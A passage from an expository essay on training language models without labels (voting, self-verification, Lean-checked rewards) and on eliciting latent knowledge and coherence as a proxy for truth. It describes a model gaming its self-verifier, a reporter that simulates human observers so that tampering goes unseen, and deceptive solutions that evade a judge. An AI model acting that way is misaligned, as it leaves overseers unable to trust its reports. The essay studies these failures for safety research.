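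RESTRAIN also stayed stable for longer than majority voting, which collapsed after about 50 steps, while RESTRAIN was still improving after 1,500. Without the fixed problem weights, RESTRAIN's accuracy also dropped sharply at around 50 steps, and recomputing the weights during training caused a collapse at around 100. Much of the stability therefore seems to come from measuring agreement once, before training can inflate it.

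The method is very sensitive to its settings. Changing the threshold from three votes to two or five cut the average to 42.5% or 43.0%, respectively. Doubling the penalty cut it to 39.1%, about a point above the untrained model. Yu and colleagues compared these settings on labeled benchmarks, and a developer without labels would have trouble finding the ones that work. Yang and colleagues are similarly critical of other refinements of voting, which they say reduce confirmation bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

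### One model as solver and verifier

A verifier can use information that voting ignores, because it reads the reasoning as well as the final answer. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) train one model to both solve problems and verify solutions. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem, then judges up to eight of those that reach the majority answer. If it approves more than half of the solutions it judges, the majority answer becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, training skips the problem.

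The verifier's training labels come from the votes. Training rewards it for marking solutions with the majority answer correct and a solution with the rarest answer incorrect. When the majority is wrong, this teaches the verifier to accept a wrong answer. The verifier can still improve if most majority answers are right and it learns signs of bad reasoning that apply to many problems.

On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the share of wrong solutions the verifier rejected rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected only about 5% of right ones. If 70 of 100 majority answers are right, a filter with those rates leaves a set about 82% right, and the remaining errors are ones the model itself accepted as right.

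Pan and colleagues report average gains of 4.7–5.9 points over majority voting across three models when each model could retry after rejecting its own answer. On first attempts, the gains were 2.7–3.8 points.

Adding a verifier creates a second place where a constant solution can appear. When the model had to give verdicts without reasoning first, its verdicts shrank to stock phrases such as "The answer is correct" within 100 steps. In a related method that didn't balance the verifier's positive and negative examples, the verifier came to reject almost everything, and final accuracy fell from about 45% to nearly zero.

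CoVerRL avoided both problems, but its runs lasted only two passes through MATH. Shafayat and colleagues saw majority voting collapse on MATH only after more than two passes, though they used a different model. CoVerRL's runs are too short to show whether it prevents collapse or delays it.

### When checking is easier than solving

Some questions come with a rule for checking the answer. In the number puzzle Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 7 and a target of 38, one solution is 6 × 7 − 4. Four numbers can form up to 7,680 expressions (24 orders, 64 choices of operations and 5 ways to place brackets), but checking one takes a single calculation. A computer can also run a program against tests or check an integral numerically.

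He et al. tested self-verification on 4,000 Countdown puzzles. The model proposed an expression, then judged in response to a second prompt whether it used each number exactly once and equaled the target. The model's answer, "True" or "False", determined the reward. This led to higher accuracy than rewarding confidence on both models they tried.

The model did appear to game the check for a while. Around step 200, its verdicts matched the true result less often, which He and colleagues attribute to the model trying to exploit its verifier. Agreement then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. Agreement just over 50% is weak for a true-or-false verdict, so the rising accuracy is better evidence.

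Self-verification also depends on how well the model follows the checking instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two prompts, the one that told it not to look for its own solution and to reject blank or invalid expressions immediately. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both prompts, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

An ordinary program can check Countdown answers perfectly without labels. Self-verification is more useful when the rule is easy to state in words but hard to program. It helps much less when checking an answer is as hard as finding one.

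### Rewarding proved answers

JURY-RL, from Chen and colleagues, uses the votes only to choose which answer to check. The checking is done in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a mathematical proof. For each problem:

1. The model being trained writes eight solutions, and the most common answer becomes the candidate.
2. A second model translates the question and the candidate answer into a formal statement in Lean, with up to eight tries.
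3. A third model compares the translations with the original question and selects one.
4. A fourth model makes up to 16 attempts at a proof, and Lean checks them.
5. If a proof passes, each solution with the candidate answer earns 1 and the others earn 0.

A missing proof doesn't mean that the answer is wrong, since the translation or the proof search may have failed. In that case, the rewards come from a fallback rule called ResZero. Let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the votes. For a rollout outside the majority, let $z_i$ be the share of the other non-majority rollouts that give the same answer, and let $\bar z$ be the average of these values. The rewards are

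$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\alpha + c\alpha^2 & \text{with the majority answer} \\ \alpha(z_i - \bar z) + c\alpha^2 & \text{with any other answer} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is 0.01. If seven of eight rollouts answer 0 and there is no proof, GRPO turns these rewards into an advantage of +2.65 for the dissenter and −0.38 for each of the others. Majority voting would give exactly the opposite, so ResZero works against a slide towards a constant answer. Once all eight answer 0, however, every reward is zero and the problem no longer affects the model. A unanimous mistake therefore earns nothing, but this problem alone can't correct it either.

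The rule is less sensible when the minority is split. If four rollouts give the majority answer, three give a second answer and one gives a third, their advantages are about −0.02, +0.84 and −2.42 respectively. The second answer gains the most, although it has no proof either, and the third is heavily penalized even if it is right.

### Whether Lean proves the right statement

Lean checks the formal statement, which may not match the question. One of Chen and colleagues' examples asks for the maximum of $xy(72-3x-4y)$ for positive $x$ and $y$ with $3x+4y<72$. The answer is 1152, and their system proved it. Suppose the translation had left out the word "positive", so that the expression had no upper limit. Lean's standard mathematics library defines the least upper bound of a set of real numbers as 0 when the set has no upper bound. Lean could then accept a valid proof that the "maximum" is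 0, and a model that answered 0 to everything would earn a reward.

Step 3 is meant to catch such errors. On MATH-500, about one in eight of the translations it approved did not match the question, and on two outside benchmarks about one in five did not. Of the answers that JURY-RL accepted on its training set, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% for a language model acting as judge. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining errors mainly to translation. The system also stores its verdicts, so a bad translation can reward the same wrong answer on every pass. But the model being trained supplies only the answer, not the formal statement or the proof, so it has little room to game the check.

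The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and coding, after training on 7,500 MATH problems:

| Model | Before training | Majority votes | JURY-RL | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 24.0% | 32.6% | 35.4% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.0% | 30.9% | 31.9% | 31.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 41.4% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

JURY-RL matched gold labels on average, and its accuracy kept rising through six passes over the data, while two confidence rewards collapsed. But another experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that results vary a lot between runs. A version that rewards the majority answer when there is no proof scored only 28.3% on the smaller Qwen model and 34.2% on the larger. They conclude that rewarding unproved answers speeds up collapse. By their formula, though, this version rewards the majority answer whether or not there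 is a proof, so it is identical to ordinary majority voting. The two should have scored about the same, but their scores differ by more than JURY-RL's lead over majority voting. Perhaps only some of the runs had collapsed by the time of the test.

The formal check seems more likely than the other methods to prevent collapse, because a false consensus normally earns no reward however long training lasts. But it is slow. On Qwen2.5-7B, it initially added about 200 seconds to a 100-second training step, though reusing stored verdicts reduces this later. The check also works only for questions that a person or model can state formally.

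### Deciding when to stop

Where collapse remains possible, a developer can try to stop training before it happens, but can't tell when from the majority-vote reward, which keeps rising after accuracy peaks. Penalizing the model for moving away from the original model doesn't solve this. When He et al. added such a penalty, it delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

Some warning signs need no labels, such as a sudden drop in the number of distinct answers. JURY-RL offers another, the share of problems whose majority answer has a proof. That share rose from 53.0% to 70.7% over 400 steps in one run, and a fall would be a good reason to stop training. Outside mathematics, though, a slow decline could still go unnoticed.

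A small set of labeled questions, kept out of training, measures accuracy directly. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the set has $n$ randomly chosen questions, the standard error of the measurement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

for 100 questions at 80% accuracy. A single measurement would therefore usually fall between about 72% and 88%. Halving the error to 2 points takes 400 questions.

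A hundred questions are enough to detect a collapse from 80% to 10%, but not to find the exact peak in accuracy. Suppose that between two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), seven answers go from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Measured accuracy falls by 4 points, but the standard error of that change is about 3 points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. Picking the best of many checkpoints also tends to select one whose score is too high by chance. If 20 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 80% and independent measurement errors, the best would score about 87% on average. A developer who wants an unbiased estimate of the chosen checkpoint's accuracy needs a second labeled set.

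More labels don't help if the real task is harder than the check set. People can most easily label questions that they find easy, and the model's most frequent answer is probably right on most of those. Suppose training makes the model always give the answer it already gives most often. Accuracy then rises to 100% on yes/no questions that it used to get right 60% of the time, but falls to zero on harder ones that it used to get right 40% of the time. A check set containing only the easier questions would show steady improvement, however many questions it had.

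## Relying on coherence where people cannot check the answers

A labeled check set can reveal that training has gone wrong, but only on questions that people can answer. Label-free signals would be most useful on questions that people can't answer. If correct answers had a recognisable property, such as fitting with everything else a model has learned, developers could use it to supervise systems whose answers nobody can judge.

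### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. (The 2023 paper on "quirky" models has a similar title but is a different work.) In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes the current camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

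Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, but to forecast it correctly, the predictor would probably have to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, means getting that information out of the predictor.

An obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the training answers for simple situations where they are sure what happened. Two different reporters would get all of these right. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal representation of the room into an answer. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, and the training data contains no such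 cases. If the people who label the data make occasional mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes.

### Checking a reporter for consistency

Christiano and colleagues considered comparing a reporter's answers across many situations. For example, tampering might be obvious in one sequence of actions and invisible in another that is nearly identical. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case is probably simulating a person.

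A subtler check is to look for odd correlations between reports. Suppose an innocent-looking memory access is the start of an attack on the camera. When the actions include it, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and, independently, a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person sees nothing special in the memory access and puts both tampering and a successful defence at 1%, so if the diamond looks safe, the person finds the two explanations equally likely. A human simulator would then report tampering in about 25% of all cases and a successful defence in another 25%, but hardly ever both. Unrelated events that common would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator's reports have no such gap between expected and reported overlap, so training could penalise the gap.

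The counterexample is a reporter that looks for these patterns and adjusts its answers to remove them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise the consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. Cheating might also take less computation than honesty. The reporter has to know in which direction people's expectations are wrong, but it might learn this from a model only twice the size of the person's instead of running the predictor many times. If the predictor is a trillion times larger than the person's model, running the smaller model repeatedly adds almost no computation by comparison. They concede that this argument is far from conclusive and that some check might still make honesty take much less computation than cheating.

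They also proposed using consistency to find the translator. A person might describe diamonds as rare, hard, sparkly and present in the Earth's mantle, and the designers could then search for any function of the predictor's internals that fits what people know about diamonds. Such a function might be simpler than one that simulates a whole person. However, the human simulator fits those facts too, so the designers would need a way to exclude it from the search, and it isn't clear that one exists.

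Christiano and colleagues were most excited about an approach based on why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes is usually still there after 11. The direct translator's answers might follow this pattern because of a strong connection between two neurons in the predictor, while the human simulator's answers follow it because the simulator searches for explanations that make sense to a person. Training could favor the translator if it could distinguish these reasons, but they had no precise definition of a reason.

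Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that uses feedback and depends only on a system's behavior is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect during training. Training may instead produce a system that simulates the evaluation. Consistency checks on a reporter's answers also depend only on behavior, so the result seems to apply to them too. However, the theorem doesn't show that dishonest reporters are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a network's internal computation.

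### The theoretical case for coherence

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer the most developed argument that coherent answers should tend to be correct. They define the coherence of a set of answers $a_1, \dots, a_k$ as

$$\chi = \sum_{n=1}^{k} \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

where $P$ is a pretrained model's probability for each answer after it has seen the earlier ones. The sum is the logarithm of the joint probability of all the answers. (Internal Coherence Maximization instead predicts each label from all the others.) An ideal compression program would need $-\chi$ bits to store the answers, so the most coherent set is also the most compressible.

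Their argument has four steps:

1. Some questions have gold labels, but many complete sets of answers fit those labels and are wrong elsewhere.
2. Few sets of answers have short descriptions, so one that does is less likely to fit the labels by luck.
3. The length of a description depends on the model that does the compressing. The guarantee is best when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the source of correct answers.
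4. A pretrained model is the best available approximation to that source, so developers should prefer answers that are coherent under a pretrained model.

The second step rests on a standard result. If a set of answers takes $L$ bits to describe and there are $N$ randomly chosen gold labels, then with probability $1-\delta$ its accuracy on the labels differs from its overall accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

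With 100 bits, 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, the difference is at most 19 percentage points. (Qiu and colleagues' printed version subtracts the term containing $\delta$, presumably by mistake, since that would make the guarantee tighter as the required confidence increased.) With no labels, $N$ is zero and there is no guarantee.

For the third step, write $\ell$ for $\log_2(1/\delta)$, which grows as the guarantee becomes more certain. Qiu and colleagues prove that accuracy is at least

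$$E_Q[\alpha] - \sqrt{2\ell/N} + \sqrt{(2+o(1))/(N\ell)}\;\big(H[Q] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)\big)$$

where $Q$ describes the source of correct answers and $E_Q[\alpha]$ is the average accuracy of answers drawn from it. Only the last term depends on the model $P$, and it is largest when $P$ is closest to $Q$. This is the sense in which a good pretrained model is optimal.

The theorem requires $\ell$ to be much larger than the number of bits in the answers, which Qiu and colleagues call a strong assumption. If $\ell$ were ten times larger for the 100-bit answers, reducing the subtracted term to 10 points would take 200,000 labels, and the last term, which contains the whole benefit of a better model, would be at most about one point.

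The theorem also does not directly cover training without labels. Extending it to that case depends on a conjecture that a pretrained model already encodes the examples it learned from, so that maximizing coherence alone is equivalent to fitting those examples with a penalty for long descriptions. The conjecture is supported by a heuristic argument but has not been proved.

Even with a perfect model of the source, the most coherent answers are not always the most accurate. In an example that Qiu and colleagues use to explain coherence, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The other 70% divide evenly among four combinations of other choices, such as mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair of answers, and someone guessing a stranger's habits is most likely to get both right by choosing it. But 35% of people choose mustard for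 burgers and 35% choose ketchup for fries, so guessing mustard and ketchup would get more individual answers right on average.

The experiments are small. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related math problems, as well as solutions meant to be wrong but convincing. A judge model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored them individually, but the honest solutions gained more probability when it read them together. Measuring coherence therefore detected deception that scoring each solution individually had missed. GPT-5 was deceiving on request, and Qiu and colleagues don't know whether the result would hold for a model that had learned to deceive.

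In another experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems, using its other answers as examples. With the best of four settings, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires gold labels. Some preliminary runs collapsed, and the team stabilised them by drawing half the samples with the original prompt.

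They also compared pretrained models with chat models and models trained to reason. As the models grew, coherence under the pretrained models tracked answer quality best, and coherence under the chat models tracked it worst. This fits the theory, but the quality scores were ratings of just eight models on LMArena, where people vote for the response they prefer. Those votes are a doubtful measure of truth on questions the voters can't judge.

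### When the popular answer is false

A pretrained model approximates the source of its training text, including the mistakes many people make. Suppose that ten yes/no questions all depend on one popular myth. Of the people who write about it, 60% believe the myth and answer all ten questions accordingly, while 40% answer all ten correctly. A model that has learned this mixture perfectly gives the ten mythical answers a joint probability of 0.6, the ten correct answers 0.4, and any set that mixes the two 0. Coherence therefore rules out the mixed sets, but the mythical answers score higher (−0.74) than the correct ones (−1.32).

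One gold label on any of the ten questions would determine the answers to the other nine, because people who believe the myth answer all ten incorrectly. Labels on unrelated subjects would help only if the model could learn from them which kind of writer is reliable.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a similar effect in small models trained on a mixture of correct and incorrect mathematics. When the incorrect answers all followed one false rule, models of four sizes preferred the correct answer in only 43.5–48.8% of comparisons. Much of the shortfall from 50% arose because the false answers were slightly shorter. When the errors followed no single rule, models preferred the correct answers, but partly because the probability of an error was split among many alternatives. For a model with 86 million parameters, counting the alternatives together cut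 the advantage over chance from 27.6 points to 9.0.

Qiu and colleagues reply to a version of this objection about conspiracy theories. They argue that most such theories contradict the training data, so they start with low coherence, and that models that reason better will find more of the hidden contradictions. This answer is reasonable for theories that few people believe, but weaker for a widespread myth. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether these signals are enough to single out the truth. They also warn that maximizing coherence can do unlimited damage to accuracy when the questions have little to do with the labeled examples, and questions beyond human judgment may well be like this.

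### Coherence in philosophy

Coherentism is the philosophical view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two classic objections. A coherent set of beliefs can have no connection to the world, because coherence concerns only how beliefs relate to one another. Other sets of beliefs that contradict it may also be just as coherent, like the 64 consistent answer patterns for six X-ray questions.

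In 1946, C. I. Lewis compared coherent beliefs to unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. They are unlikely to invent the same falsehood, so their agreement is evidence that the story is true. Lewis thought each report needed some credibility of its own, but Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement could be enough without it.

Erik Olsson proved in 2002 that Lewis was right if the reports are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one report doesn't help us predict another. Each report then multiplies the odds of the claim by some factor. A worthless report has a factor of 1, so any number of worthless reports leaves the odds unchanged. If each report has a factor of 1.5, ten reports raise the probability of a claim from 1% to 37%. But if nine of the witnesses merely repeat the first, the probability rises only to 1.5%.

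Michael Huemer made a similar argument against BonJour in 1997 but later changed his mind. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he points out that the argument assumes conditional independence. Without that assumption, coherence could provide more support, but a shared source of error also makes witnesses dependent.

In 1994, Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a different problem, which the encyclopedia illustrates with a bird called Tweety. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes the set more coherent but less probable, since all three claims can't be more likely to be true than the first two. Trenton Merricks replied in *On Behalf of the Coherentist* that the important question is whether each belief becomes more probable in the larger set. Luc Bovens and Olsson added in 2002 that the calculation should include the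 fact that somebody reported each claim. A larger and more coherent set of reported claims can then be more probable than a smaller one.

This answered Klein and Warfield's argument against coherence, but stronger results followed. In 2003, Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published an example of two sets of three claims in which one set is more probable than the other if the witnesses are less reliable, but less probable if they are more reliable. Whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is therefore more likely to be true at some level of reliability. Olsson proved a related result in 2005 using two witnesses who make the same claim. Both results hold even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible. No measure of coherence can therefore guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is more likely to be true, even when other conditions are equal.

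Coherence can still be a useful guide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Staffan Angere's computer simulations found that the more coherent set of claims was usually the more probable one, under almost all the established measures of coherence. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a new measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably our best guide when direct evidence is missing. For example, they consider a set of studies reporting melting glaciers, rising seas and warmer surface water more plausible than a set whose findings conflict.

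Their defence assumes that the information comes from independent and partly reliable sources. Studies by separate teams using different instruments may come close to meeting this assumption. A language model's answers all come from one network trained on one body of text, so they are more like testimony from witnesses who have heard each other's stories.

### Failures that nobody notices

Suppose a company uses a label-free method to find cases where its AI agents broke the law in ways that people would miss. The company's reviewers will get a list of suspicious cases that they can't confirm, whether the method works or has only learned to flag long transcripts. Gold labels would distinguish the two situations, but if the company had those for every case, it wouldn't need the method.

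Canavan and colleagues give the example of undetected law-breaking and warn that such a failure could go unnoticed until it became catastrophic. They think that results on GSM8K and standard preference datasets would probably make a method look better than it is, so they advise testing methods on datasets that contain the difficulties of the intended use. They had not tested models that deliberately interfere with the method. Such interference could be a serious problem when the method is meant to catch misbehaving models.

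The company could also plant violations and count how many the method finds. Christiano and colleagues considered a similar test for the vault, in which a trusted person would operate the machinery, try to fool the people watching, and then supply the correct labels. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates an observer careful enough to catch every trick a person could think of. Such a reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

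How far to rely on a label-free signal should therefore depend on the cost of an error and the chance of someone noticing it. The examples below are rough judgments:

| Use | Cost of an error | Whether anyone would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting answers for a sound proof checker to test | Wasted computation | Immediately |
| Training a chat assistant | Worse answers for users | Often, through complaints and tests |
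| Answering specialist medical questions | Harm to patients | Sometimes, and perhaps too late |
| Clearing AI agents of hidden rule-breaking | Possibly catastrophic | Perhaps never |

A method that often fails can still be worth using for the first of these, because the checker discards its mistakes. For the last, good average accuracy on ordinary benchmarks is weak evidence, because the violations that matter most may look least like the test cases.

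Researchers in 2026 disagreed about how much optimising for coherence could eventually achieve. Qiu and colleagues hoped that a large reasoning model could examine all the subjects in its training data and "discover the belief system that most coherently explains the world". But they recommended stopping when accuracy or readability starts to decline, to avoid optimising coherence too far, which assumes that someone can measure the decline. Canavan and colleagues were more cautious, having found no method that performed reliably on all three of their challenges.

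Label-free signals are safer for raising alarms than for giving approval. If a model gives contradictory answers about whether the diamond is in the room, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can investigate without knowing which. Christiano and colleagues recommend training many different reporters and treating an action as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary investigation, but a theft goes undetected only if every reporter misses it. They caution that this would fail if training rewarded the reporters for alarming answers or for disagreeing with one another. It would also fail if all the reporters learned to simulate people, because they would all miss the same thefts.
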